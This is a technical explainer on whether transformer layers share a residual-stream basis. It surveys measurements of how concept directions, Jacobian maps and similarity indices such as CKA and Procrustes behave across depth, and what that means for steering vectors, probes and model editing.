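# The Shared Residual-Basis Assumption in Interpretability, Steering and Model Editing

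## The residual stream and what it means for layers to share a basis

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Interpretability researchers study what those vectors encode. Steering adds a vector during a run to shift the model's behaviour, and model editing rewrites some of the weights, for instance to replace a stored fact. Methods in all three fields often take a vector found at one layer and use it at another. They rely on the shared-basis assumption that a direction has the same meaning and effect at different layers, so vectors can move between layers unchanged.

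### How layers read and write

At each token position a transformer keeps one running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. If h(l) is the value of that vector on entering layer l, then

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

where F is whatever the layer computes, a different function at each layer. The value at a given layer and position is an activation. F has two parts. An attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time: it multiplies by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up for each token. At the other end a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the last activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

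*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) supplied much of the vocabulary for this arrangement. It describes the residual stream as a communication channel that computes nothing itself and through which layers exchange all their information. A layer reads by multiplying the stream by an input matrix, and writes by multiplying its result by an output matrix and adding the product to the stream. Layers can write to separate subspaces because the stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, while one attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) often uses only 64 or 128. Space is still scarce, since halfway through a 50-layer model the MLP units in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions a hundred to one. "Once added, information persists in a subspace unless another layer actively deletes it," and the paper reports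 hints that some MLP units and attention heads free up space by writing the negative of what they read.

*Talking Heads* documents such channels in working models. Earlier layers write features into low-dimensional subspaces, including a three-dimensional one in GPT-2, and later layers read them.

This picture leaves out normalization. Before most reads, a transformer rescales the stream. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies learned weights; RMSNorm, a common variant, skips the subtraction. Everything but the division is a fixed operation that one can merge into the neighbouring matrices. The division depends on the whole vector, so anything a layer adds to the stream slightly changes how strongly every later layer reads everything else. The division also makes a vector's effect depend on its size relative to the stream.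 The stream grows with depth, and *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that each new update is therefore smaller relative to what has accumulated. A vector of length 5 may have a large effect at layer 3 and very little at layer 30, even if its direction means the same thing at both.

### Three claims under one name

In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Chris Krapu asked why the word "dog" should have anything to do with the same dimension in layers 2, 3 and 4, when neither the training nor the structure of the model seems to call for it. Krapu was puzzled by the logit lens, a method that decodes middle layers with the unembedding. The researcher who writes as nostalgebraist answered in one line: "Because the model has residual connections." That settles less than it seems to, because three different claims go by the name of a shared basis:

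- (a) All layers add their outputs into one vector space.
- (b) A concept keeps the same direction at every depth.
- (c) A vector inserted at different depths has the same effect.

Residual connections guarantee that layers share a single vector space. The update adds coordinate 12 of one layer's output to coordinate 12 of the next layer's, and the sum would make no sense if the two outputs were in different spaces.

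This holds for the standard design, but some recent models depart from it. Hyper-connections replace the single stream with several parallel ones, which learned matrices mix at every layer. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability techniques implicitly assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large production model with four streams. In layers 22 to 42 the mixing matrices are close to the identity, so each stream behaves much like an ordinary residual stream. Replacing those matrices with exact identities raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 1.9%, compared with 41% for the same change in layers 0 to 21. Streams 0 and 1 dominate most reads in the first half of the network, and streams 2 and 3 dominate most reads in the second. Someone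 who found a vector in stream 0 at layer 5 and inserted it into stream 0 at layer 35 would therefore probably be writing to a stream that few blocks there mainly read from. In another design, Attention Residuals, each layer takes a weighted mixture of all earlier outputs instead of their plain sum, with weights that depend on the content.

A feature direction is the direction along which the model encodes a concept at a given layer. The update rule doesn't determine whether a concept keeps the same direction across layers, so this has to be measured. Layer 10 can read "dog" along one direction and write a refined version along another. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compared steering directions for risk-taking with their counterparts at other layers, in four models of 28 to 34 layers. The cosine (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated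 ones) was about 0.5 at a distance of two layers and near chance at eight. One direction, built from risk-taking personas, was an exception, with a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 even at a distance of 14 to 16 layers. So concepts in the same model can differ in whether they keep their direction, which fits the remark in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) that some feature directions keep their meaning across layers, although representations in general depend on depth.

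Even if a concept has the same direction at every layer, adding that direction at different layers can have different effects. Suppose the direction for "the text is in French" is identical at layers 5 and 25, but only layers 10 to 15 act on it. Inserting the vector at layer 5 changes the output, but inserting it at layer 25 does very little. Conversely, a model's own direction for a concept may have changed by layer 20 while later layers still respond to the old one, in which case the old vector still works.

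### A shared basis is not a privileged basis

Krapu's question also raised the separate issue of whether individual coordinates are special. A basis is privileged if something in the model or its training encourages features to line up with single coordinates, so that "dimension 12" is worth looking at by itself. In theory the residual stream has no privileged basis, because every layer reads and writes through arbitrary matrices. One could rotate the whole stream, rotate all those matrices to match, and get the same model with different coordinates. Concepts that kept the same direction from layer to layer would still do so after the rotation. As Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026) explain in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, in a network with nonlinear residual layers this works only if every layer uses the same change of basis.

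Trained models nevertheless have a privileged basis. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that in a 200-million-parameter model, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, that sometimes took extreme values. As a general test, they measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are. If features pointed in random directions, an activation's coordinates should follow a roughly normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured values were far higher, but randomly rotating the activations reduced them to almost exactly 3.

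They then trained one model in which the stream and the layers' computations used different bases, and another in which every read and write went through its own random rotation. Both learned as well as the ordinary model, so transformers do not need special coordinates. They suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it rescales each weight's update separately and so favours the coordinates in which the weights are stored. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation. In its experiments, small models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent showed no privileged basis.

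None of this shows whether concepts keep the same direction across layers. In the model with independent rotations, the weights could absorb each rotation during training, so directions in the stream could be as stable or unstable as they would be without the rotations. The earlier points are still a reason not to infer stable concept directions from continuous coordinates or similar activations. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, found that individual coordinates of the stream are strongly continuous from layer to layer. A few large, persistent coordinates would contribute to that continuity and raise the cosine between activations at neighbouring layers, even if the directions for "dog" or "French" were changing.

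### The map between two layers

A method that carries a vector from layer l to a later layer m needs a map, even if it is implicit. The map can be the identity, which leaves the vector unchanged, a fitted map estimated from data, or a causal map derived from the model's response to a small change.

The simplest fitted map is a linear regression. In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) ran 9,000 Wikipedia sentences through a model, recorded the activation at a random position at both layers, and chose the matrix A that minimizes the summed squared distance between A·h(l) and h(m). On held-out sentences, A predicted the later activation better than the identity did throughout GPT-2. In BERT, an older model that fills in masked words, the identity failed completely between most pairs of layers. The comparison is slightly unfair as a test of whether directions drift, because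 the identity also does worse when activations only grow longer or shift by a constant. But it does show how much accuracy researchers lose in predicting the later activation when they implicitly use the identity.

A causal map comes from calculus. Add a small vector v to the stream at layer l. The next activation changes by v itself plus the change in the layer's output, which to first order is J·v, where J is the Jacobian of F: the matrix of its slopes at the current activation. So v leaves the layer as (I + J)·v, with I the identity matrix. The next layer does the same to whatever it receives, and by layer m the inserted vector has become

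(I + J(m−1)) · … · (I + J(l+1)) · (I + J(l)) · v

For two layers, the product (I + J(2))·(I + J(1)) expands to I + J(1) + J(2) + J(2)·J(1). The I term carries the original write forward unchanged. The next two terms are each layer's direct response to that write, and the last is the second layer's response to the first layer's response. Over ten layers the expansion has 1,024 terms, and assuming a shared basis means keeping only the identity term and ignoring the rest.

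Elhage and colleagues (2021) define "virtual weights" between two layers by multiplying the first layer's output matrix directly by the second layer's input matrix. This measures the direct path, which excludes any response from the layers in between. Treating the map between the two layers as the identity is correct for that path, apart from the normalization scale. It is an assumption when applied to the total effect, which includes those responses.

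The slopes in J depend on the activation, so strictly speaking each input has its own causal map. Attention also carries a change at one position to later positions. To address both, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* maps a layer to the final layer using the mean Jacobian over a thousand prompts, over the positions where a change is made, and over all the later positions it can reach.

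Fitted maps can disagree with causal maps because they capture correlation rather than influence. Suppose the features "Paris" and "France" always occur together in the training text, but only "France" affects some later layer. A regression cannot separate their effects and may well attribute part of the effect of "France" to "Paris". The Jacobian assigns no effect to "Paris", and inserting the "Paris" vector alone would confirm this. The regression would still work well for predicting what an ordinary activation turns into.

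### A two-dimensional example

Take a stream with only two dimensions, and let every layer respond to the stream in the same way, through the matrix J with rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0). This layer takes whatever it receives, turns it a quarter-circle, halves it, and adds the result. Insert v = (1, 0) and follow it:

| Layers passed | What the layer adds | Vector on arrival | Reading along (1, 0) |
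|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (0, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | 1 |
| 2 | (−0.25, 0.5) | (0.75, 1) | 0.75 |
| 3 | (−0.5, 0.375) | (0.25, 1.375) | 0.25 |
| 4 | (−0.6875, 0.125) | (−0.4375, 1.5) | −0.4375 |

Each layer turned the vector by about 27 degrees and lengthened it by 12%, so after four layers it had turned 106 degrees. Anyone who reads along (1, 0) at that point gets a negative number and concludes that the opposite of the concept is present, even though the original write, (1, 0), is still one of the terms in the final sum.

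Anyone who knows the map between the layers can recover the original vector exactly. Applying the inverse of the four-layer product to (−0.4375, 1.5) returns (1, 0). The same inverse shows what to insert when steering. For (1, 0) to arrive at the later layer, one must insert roughly (−0.18, −0.61) at the earlier one, which is very different from the target.

Real layers can respond more strongly than the toy layer in the two-dimensional example. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed exact Jacobians for three models on 1,000 text samples. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio of the size of the layer's response, J, to the size of the whole map, I + J, falls from 0.963 in the early layers to 0.518 in the late ones. The toy layer's ratio is 0.447, so by this measure it is closer to the identity than any layer in that range. However, a few strongly amplified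 directions can account for much of the measured size, so a typical direction in Llama may turn less than the ratio suggests.

A second measure tests whether the directions that a layer amplifies most point the same way at its output as at its input. The overlap is 0.04 at layer 2, where chance would give 0.016, and 0.70 at layer 29. Together, the two measures indicate that the identity is a poor guess early in the network and a more defensible one late.

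Fernando and Guitchounts also report that about 98% of the eigenvalues of these Jacobians are complex, which indicates rotation. This finding carries less weight because a random real matrix of Llama's width, 4,096, has only about 50 real eigenvalues, so nearly 99% of its eigenvalues are complex too.

The product over all layers is further from the identity than any single layer is. For the full depth of Llama, its effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry most of the output, is 6.7, compared with 436 for the last layer alone and 4,096 for the identity. More than seven features may still get through, because effective rank gives little weight to weaker directions. But two vectors inserted at the first layer are likely to become much more similar by the last.

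A useful test for any method that carries vectors between layers is to ask at which layer the vector was estimated, at which layer it is used, and what map connects the two. A steering vector estimated and added at layer 12 passes this test, since the model's own layers carry it onward. Adding the same vector at layers 12 to 20 assumes an identity map from layer 12 to each of the eight later layers. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) is a less obvious case. It normalizes the length of the activations at six neighbouring layers and passes all six through one learned projection. Normalizing removes the difference in scale, but sharing a projection still assumes that directions mean much the same thing across the six layers, which is less risky over a short window than a long one.

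### Is the residual stream linear?

Elhage and colleagues (2021) wrote that the residual stream has a "deeply linear structure", and people often cite this as a reason to trust methods that add vectors or decode middle layers. The computer scientist John Hewitt objects in an undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. A late activation can be written as the sum of everything that earlier layers added, but inserting a vector v at some layer does not just add v, or some simple function of v, to that activation. Every layer after the insertion computes its contribution from a changed input, through nonlinear functions and normalization, so the other terms of the sum change too. Hewitt adds that a network with no residual connections is "linear" in the same empty sense, because its activation is also a weighted sum of all earlier outputs, with weight one on the latest and zero on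 the rest. He concludes that methods should be justified by their empirical results, not by the architecture.

This seems right as a point of logic. In the two-dimensional example, every layer is perfectly linear, but v still changes as it passes through them. Linearity makes the map the same for every input, but not necessarily the identity. A highly nonlinear model could also satisfy the shared-basis assumption quite well along a particular direction, if the layers in between hardly responded to it.

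The comparison with non-residual networks, however, understates how much residual connections matter. An inserted vector is multiplied by a product of J's in a non-residual network and by a product of (I + J)'s in a residual one. Where J is small, the first product shrinks towards zero and the second stays near the identity. Residual connections therefore make the shared-basis assumption a reasonable first guess, though they do not make it true. Hewitt concedes something similar, suggesting that they probably make it easier for training to find functions that use the additive flow of information. Hewitt also places a normalization after the MLP and concludes that the MLP's write is not linear even in its own hidden units. This applies only to some models. In the common design, the normalization comes before the MLP, and the write is linear in the hidden units.

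In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the division in every LayerNorm of the GPT-2 models with a fixed constant, one block at a time, fine-tuning as they went. Prediction loss rose only slightly, by about 0.03 for the largest model on its validation text. They then tested a standard shortcut that estimates each attention head's direct effect on the output scores while holding the normalization scale fixed. Its average error was 49% of the average effect in the original GPT-2 Small and zero without LayerNorm. This removes one of the two main problems Hewitt identified, though only in fine-tuned copies of an old family of models. Attribution patching, which uses slopes to approximate the effect of replacing an activation, did not become significantly more accurate, probably because the other problem, the nonlinearity in attention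 and the MLPs, remained.

A different kind of reply is that the model, though not linear, may be nearly linear locally. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that if one freezes the gates, normalization scales and attention patterns at their values for one input, a linear map reproduces the model's output for that input to about one part in a million. But the map applies only to that input, and inserting a vector would change the parts that were frozen.

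*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) comes closer to answering Hewitt because it tests whether the slopes at one input resemble those at another. It compares 50 Jacobians in pairs at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was weaker in the middle layers, where much steering takes place. There, even prompts about a single concept scored only around 0.5. The score compares only the directions that come out of a layer, not the inputs that lead to them, so two Jacobians could score well and still send a given v to different places.

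Within those limits, the result supports using one averaged causal map per layer for small insertions. The guarantee weakens quickly as insertions get larger, because the bound that Skifstad and colleagues use for the error of the linear approximation grows with the square of the change. Doubling a steering vector can therefore quadruple the part of its effect that the map does not predict.

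## Measuring how much representations move between layers

The map between layers was given in the two-dimensional example, but for a real model we have to estimate it, usually by running the same text through the model and recording the activations at both layers. Let X hold the activations from the earlier layer and Y those from the later one, with one row per token, one column per dimension of the residual stream, and the mean of each column subtracted. Most measures of movement compare X with Y, but some compare only the overall shape of the two point clouds, some track how each token's activation moves, and some follow the direction of a single concept. Two layers can therefore look almost identical on one measure and unrelated on another. The shared-basis assumption concerns representational drift, which is the change with depth in the directions that encode the same content. Several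 popular measures cannot detect this drift.

### Comparing covariance

A layer's covariance matrix, C = XᵀX / n for n tokens, records how much each dimension varies and which dimensions vary together. To compare two layers, multiply their covariance matrices entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the size of each matrix:

similarity = ⟨C(l), C(m)⟩ / (‖C(l)‖ · ‖C(m)‖)

Here ‖C‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The division removes any overall growth of the stream.

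Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, computed this measure for every pair of layers in Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. Two outlier coordinates, which first appear at layer 4, dominated the result. The measure squares variances, so a coordinate with 100 times the variance of another counts 10,000 times as much. The raw scores therefore mostly reflect which layers have the outliers. Without those two coordinates, similarity declined smoothly as the layers got further apart. The final layer often differed sharply from the ones before it.

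This drift affects how well a decoder trained at one layer works at another. In tests by Belrose and colleagues, the loss rose most when the two layers' covariances were least similar (a rank correlation of −0.78).

Covariance does not track individual tokens. If every token swapped activations with another token, the covariance would not change and the score would stay at 1. The measure also misses any rotation among directions with equal variance, so if variance is equal in every direction, the score is 1 however far the activations rotate.

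The chance score therefore depends on the cloud's shape. If the later cloud kept its shape but had a random orientation, the expected score would be √(P(l)·P(m)) / d. Here d is the width of the stream and P is the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the cloud's principal axes. P is roughly the number of dimensions in use. Oskin (2026) found in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* that P drops to about ten in the middle of models with 768 dimensions, which puts the chance score near 0.013. For a round cloud, P equals d and the chance score is 1, so the measure is useless.

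### Fitting a rotation

Procrustes analysis does use the pairing of tokens. It looks for the rotation or reflection R that brings XR as close as possible to Y. The solution takes two steps: compute the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, then set R = UVᵀ. If one also allows a single overall scaling, the share of Y that the rotation explains is

(sum of the singular values in Σ)² / (‖X‖² · ‖Y‖²)

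The remainder is whatever a rigid turn can't produce, such as stretching or newly written content. So the method measures the size of both the turn and the remainder.

Bhattacharya and Kolli (2026), in *An Analysis of Residual-Stream Geometry Across Transformer Depth*, applied it to each pair of neighbouring layers in six instruction-tuned models, on code generation and translation. The size of the rotation was nearly constant across depth, while the remainder peaked at the last transition. The total distance activations moved was typically smaller in the middle third of the layers than in the early or late layers. It hardly depended on the task, though translating into languages other than English produced more movement and a larger remainder at the final layer.

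A constant rotation could mean that the model turns its representations steadily, but it could also be an artefact. The usual measure of a rotation's size is the distance ‖R − I‖ between the rotation and the identity. If R turns everything by the same angle θ, this distance is √(2d(1 − cos θ)). For a rotation unrelated to the identity it is about √(2d), or 90.5 in a stream of width 4,096, and an estimate can be close to this value because the sample is too small. With 1,000 tokens, XᵀY has a rank of at most 1,000, so the data leave R undetermined in at least 3,096 dimensions and the software fills them in arbitrarily. Oskin, Bhattacharya and Kolli caution that their rotation sizes may be at this chance level. Their finding about the remainder doesn't depend on that distance.

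A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has 8.4 million free parameters, so it can match a small set of points fairly well even when the pairing is meaningless. The safeguards against this are to use many more tokens than dimensions, to fit R on one set of tokens and score it on another, and to repeat the fit with the rows of Y shuffled.

Oskin's own measurement passes the distance check. It used five 12-layer, 125-million-parameter models of the GPT-2 small class, trained from scratch with different random seeds. For each pair of neighbouring layers, Oskin estimated a rotation from about 250,000 token activations, without using concept labels, and then tested whether it mapped a set of concept directions from one layer to the next. The rotation achieved an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for leaving the directions unchanged. The directions turned by about 29 degrees per layer. In 768 dimensions, this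 corresponds to a distance of 13.9 from the identity, well below the 39 expected for a random rotation. A single rotation for each pair of layers kept 98–99% of its accuracy on separate inputs.

These R² values are easier to interpret as angles. The identity map's score is almost exactly 0.765, the squared cosine of 29 degrees, and the fitted rotation's score of 0.93 corresponds to about 15 degrees. The fitted rotation therefore roughly halves the identity's angular error. Over a single layer, the identity is a tolerable map, at least in small models of one architecture trained on one corpus.

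Whole activations behaved differently from concept directions. Over layers 8 to 11, the best rotation explained only 38% of the change, and the stream grew 1.74 times longer. Oskin classed 64% of the resulting activation as new content. Over layers 1 to 6, the rotation explained 33%, and 81% was new. (These percentages are not shares of one total, so they don't add up to 100%.) As a check, Oskin inserted a known rotation between two layers of a network, and the method recovered it with a score of 1.00. Existing concept directions seem to rotate together while the layers add much new content. A fitted rotation can therefore map a feature direction well but predict the next activation poorly.

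A large remainder isn't necessarily important, either. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fitted rotations between separately trained models of different languages, which differs from comparing layers but uses the same mathematics. At the best layer, the rotation matched English items to their French counterparts 98.1% of the time. The remainder was spread over many dimensions outside the target model's main directions, and more flexible maps did not improve the matching. The size of a remainder therefore has to be weighed against a test of use, such as inserting the rotated activation and checking the output.

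### Following one concept

Methods that carry a steering or probe vector depend on one direction, not the whole cloud. The standard estimate at layer l is the difference between two averages, scaled to length one:

u(l) = (mean with the concept − mean without it) / (length of that difference)

The cosine between u(l) and u(m) then tests the shared-basis assumption directly.

In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) applied this to 17 concepts, including sarcasm, negation and urgency, in 29 base models. Each concept had about 250 pairs of sentences, one expressing it and one not. Henry divided each model's layers into regions around the points where separation between the two groups peaked, then compared the concept's direction at the start and end of each region. The average cosine was 0.285, and 91.5% of the 493 combinations of concept and model were below 0.5. Even the most stable model,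 Qwen2.5-3B, averaged 0.489.

Noise in the two estimates would also lower the cosine, so even a direction that hadn't moved would score below 1. To measure this baseline, Henry split the sentence pairs in half and estimated the direction from each half at the same layer. The cosine between the two estimates was about 0.97 in seven models, but only 0.76 in Gemma-2-2B. However, Henry made this comparison at the layer where the concept separated most clearly, and the directions at the start of a region are noisier.

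If the halves agreed with a cosine of only 0.5 at the start of a region, standard corrections for noise would raise the estimated start-to-end cosine from 0.285 to about 0.35, which would still mean the concept had moved a long way.

The opposite limit is the cosine between unrelated directions. For random vectors of width d, it is typically about 1/√d, or 0.016 when d is 4,096. Real activations are concentrated in far fewer dimensions, so the cosine between unrelated concepts can be well above that. A better null baseline comes from shuffling the concept labels or comparing the directions of different concepts across the same two layers.

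Henry describes concepts as rotating and then settling, but the evidence for settling is weaker than the evidence for rotation. It comes from comparing the direction at the end of each region with the direction one layer later. The mean cosine was 0.906, but 493 of the 1,091 regions end at the model's last layer, where the direction is compared with itself. Without those, the mean is 0.828, an angle of about 34 degrees. Within regions, the average cosine per layer was about 0.7, or 45 degrees. "Settled" directions therefore still turn, though more slowly, and Henry did not measure whether they survive to the output. In a control with layers at matched depth, removing the concept at the layer just after a region worked better in only 53% of cases, no different from chance.

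*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) gives independent evidence of a slowdown. It tracked a direction for analogies across the layers of 14 models and found that the direction changed at first and then stabilized, at layer 18 of 32 in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The paper describes the best layers for steering as close to this transition, but in its results the best layer came earlier in every model, by a median of eight layers. The stability of a direction at a layer is therefore not enough reason to steer there.

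Three choices in the calculation can change the answer:

- **Sign.** Henry used absolute cosines, so a complete reversal would count as no movement. Someone who plans to add the vector needs the signed value.
- **Segmentation.** Longer regions leave more room to turn, and region length correlated at −0.53 with Henry's start-to-end cosine. Comparing layers at fixed distances avoids this.
- **Order of averaging.** To compare two concepts over a range of layers, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* recommends computing the cosine within each layer and then averaging the cosines. If both directions turn together, the comparison within a layer cancels the turn. Averaging the vectors first produces a mixture that may not match the concept's direction at any layer.

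### Rotation between prompts is a different quantity

Researchers also use "rotation" to describe how the angle between two directions, measured within each layer, changes with depth. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) instructed models to answer truthfully or to lie, computed a true-versus-false direction under each instruction, and took the cosine between the two directions at each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the directions were roughly parallel at first, then became orthogonal, and finally were nearly opposite. Their summary score is the largest drop in this cosine from any layer in the first half of the model to a later one, and it ranges from 0 to 2. The same pattern appeared when a model had to describe a scene from another person's viewpoint, so it isn't specific to lying.

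This score can be 0 in a model with severe drift, because two parallel directions would stay parallel if both turned by 29 degrees at every layer in the same way. It can also approach 2 when the honest direction doesn't move. Yang and colleagues show that the relation between two conditions changes with depth, but their result doesn't identify the map that carries the honest direction from layer 10 to layer 20.

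The result does show that mixing prompt conditions can distort the layer-to-layer measurement. If a truth direction is estimated from an equal mix of honest and lying prompts, the two contributions point in nearly opposite directions in late layers and largely cancel, leaving a small, noisy difference. Its cosine with the early direction would be low even if the direction within each condition had changed much less. Using a single prompt condition across all layers prevents this.

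### Similarity indices that ignore rotation

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is one of the most common ways to compare layers. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it to compare representations across layers and networks. In its linear form,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

CKA is the covariance similarity with the roles of tokens and dimensions exchanged. Covariance similarity compares XᵀX with YᵀY, which describe how dimensions vary together, while CKA compares XXᵀ with YYᵀ, which describe how similar the tokens are to one another. If Y is a rotation of X, the similarities between tokens stay the same and CKA is 1. Kornblith and colleagues chose this property deliberately, because there is no reason to expect two separately trained networks to use the same coordinates, and a measure that penalized rotation would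 miss what they have in common.

CKA ignores the orientation of the axes, which the shared-basis assumption depends on. When *Geometric Stability* (2026) rotated a set of activations onto its own principal axes, CKA stayed at 1.000, while an index that depends on the axes fell from 0.903 to almost zero.

Artificial changes show clearly how the measures differ. In each row below, Y is an altered copy of X, and the scores assume a large sample.

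| Change from X to Y | Covariance similarity | Best rotation | Best linear map | CKA | Cosine of a concept direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything doubles in length | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Everything reverses (Y = −X) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| The whole space rotates at random | Near chance | 1 | 1 | 1 | Near 0 |
| Dimensions stretch by different amounts | Below 1 | Below 1 | 1 | Below 1 | Below 1 for most |
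| Tokens swap activations at random | 1 | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |

Only the cosine of a concept direction registers the reversal, which would make a steering vector do the opposite of what its user intended.

CKA also has a misleading baseline. Suppose every layer adds an update with the same covariance as the others but otherwise unrelated to them. Layer 16 then contains 16 of the 32 updates present at layer 32, so their CKA is 16/32, or 0.5. For layers 31 and 32, it is 31/32, or about 0.97. Neighbouring layers look nearly the same because they contain mostly the same updates, even though each layer's update is unrelated to the others.

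Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, worked out this baseline and measured 16 language models against it. They combined the CKA scores at all distances into an "effective depth", roughly the number of distinguishable states that the stream passes through. Unrelated updates would give 2L/(L + 1) for L layers, which is always below 2. Models with at least 7 billion parameters scored between 1.15 and 2.30, despite having 32 to 64 layers. Fifteen of the 16 models scored below the baseline, largely because their updates are correlated, which makes layers more alike than accumulation alone would. Gahtan and colleagues note that these results do not rule out rotations, which CKA does not detect.

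They also found that a single token position could distort the result. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activation at the first position spikes by a factor of 310 at layer 2. Leaving out that position widened the model's gap below the baseline from 24% to 41%. Gemma-3-12B, the one model above the baseline, moved below it under every such control. An easy precaution is to run any of these measures with and without the first position, and with and without the largest coordinates.

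Sample size also matters. The ordinary estimate of CKA is too high on small samples, so *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recommends an unbiased version. Canonical correlation analysis, an older index, ignores every invertible linear map, not just rotations. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any index with that property gives all representations the same score once there are at least as many dimensions as samples. With 4,000 tokens from a model of width 4,096, canonical correlation analysis would therefore give every pair of layers the same score.

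### Why neighbouring layers match and distant ones don't

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, reported that neighbouring layers in GPT, LLaMA, OPT and other models are related almost perfectly linearly, with a score of 0.99. It is tempting to conclude that the layers share a basis. Their score, with X and Y each scaled to size one, is

1 − min over A of ‖XA − Y‖²

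The score is described as a generalized Procrustes similarity, but A can be any matrix, not just a rotation. A layer that turned every direction by 90 degrees would score 1. The result therefore supports using a fitted map between neighbouring layers, but is little evidence for using the identity.

Even as evidence of linearity, a score of 0.99 is weaker than it sounds. If a layer adds a completely unpredictable update one tenth as long as the stream, the unexplained share is 0.1² / (1 + 0.1²), or about 0.01, so the score is still 0.99. Over 30 such layers, it falls to about 0.74. Razzhigaev and colleagues similarly attribute the high scores to each block's output being small compared with the stream. When they subtracted the previous activation to score only what the block added, linearity fell substantially.

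Layers also differ in how much they add. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that the relative size of updates in Llama 3.1 70B drops sharply near the middle of the network and stays much smaller until the last few layers. A high linearity score in the second half may therefore be due more to the small size of the updates than to their simplicity.

The score can also be high by chance. A regression with d inputs fitted to n samples of pure noise explains about d/n of the variance in those samples, so 5,000 tokens at width 4,096 would give a score of roughly 0.82 even if the layers were unrelated. Testing the regression on new tokens removes this inflation.

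When activations grow longer between layers, the identity's R² falls even if their directions stay the same. If the later activations are exactly g times the earlier ones, R² is 1 − (1 − 1/g)², which is 0.82 for the 1.74-fold growth in Oskin's models. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) found that in GPT-2 run on random tokens, the average length grew about 110-fold from the embedding to the final layer, which would lower R² to 0.02. Directions also changed, since the embedding had a cosine near zero with every later layer. Rescaling the activations before comparing them separates the effect of length from that of direction.

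Small rotations between neighbouring layers can also add up to large ones, and the total depends on the planes in which they occur. Suppose every layer rotates a concept's vector by 29 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.875. The angles add if all the rotations lie in one plane, but the cosines multiply if each rotation moves part of the vector into a dimension it has not used before.

| Layers apart | Cosine if all turns share a plane | Cosine if cosines multiply |
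|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| 4 | −0.44 | 0.59 |
| 8 | −0.62 | 0.34 |

After eight layers, the shared-plane version has turned 232 degrees, so its cosine with the original direction is negative, while the other version's cosine is 0.875⁸, or about 0.34. If the turns alternated between clockwise and anticlockwise, they would cancel and the cosine would return to 1. The angle per layer therefore isn't enough to predict whether a vector from layer 12 will work at layer 20, which requires comparing those two layers directly.

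Multiplication seems to be the better rough guide, based on the risk-taking directions described earlier. Their cosine is 0.5 at two layers apart, so multiplying gives 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, at eight layers apart, which fits the near-chance value measured there. Turns in a single plane would give −0.5. The more stable persona direction fits neither pattern.

### Measuring the causal map

All the measures so far describe how the model's activations change across layers. They don't directly show where an inserted vector goes, which depends on the causal map (I + J for a single layer). Fernando and Guitchounts measured one summary of that map, the overlap between a layer's 64 most amplified input directions and its 64 strongest output directions. This overlap rises with depth in Llama 3.1 8B.

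Late layers preserve directions because their response is small compared with the identity, which explains the rise. The response itself points mostly in other directions. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed the identity and examined J alone, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 at every layer.

The null was the same network before training. Training OLMo 3 7B reduced the overlap from 0.64 to 0.43 in the early layers, from 0.95 to 0.65 in the middle layers and from 0.98 to 0.86 in the late layers. The identity is therefore a better map for a random network than for a trained one. The effective rank of the map through all the layers also fell during training, from about 326 to 42, so the network learns to funnel different inserted vectors towards a few directions.

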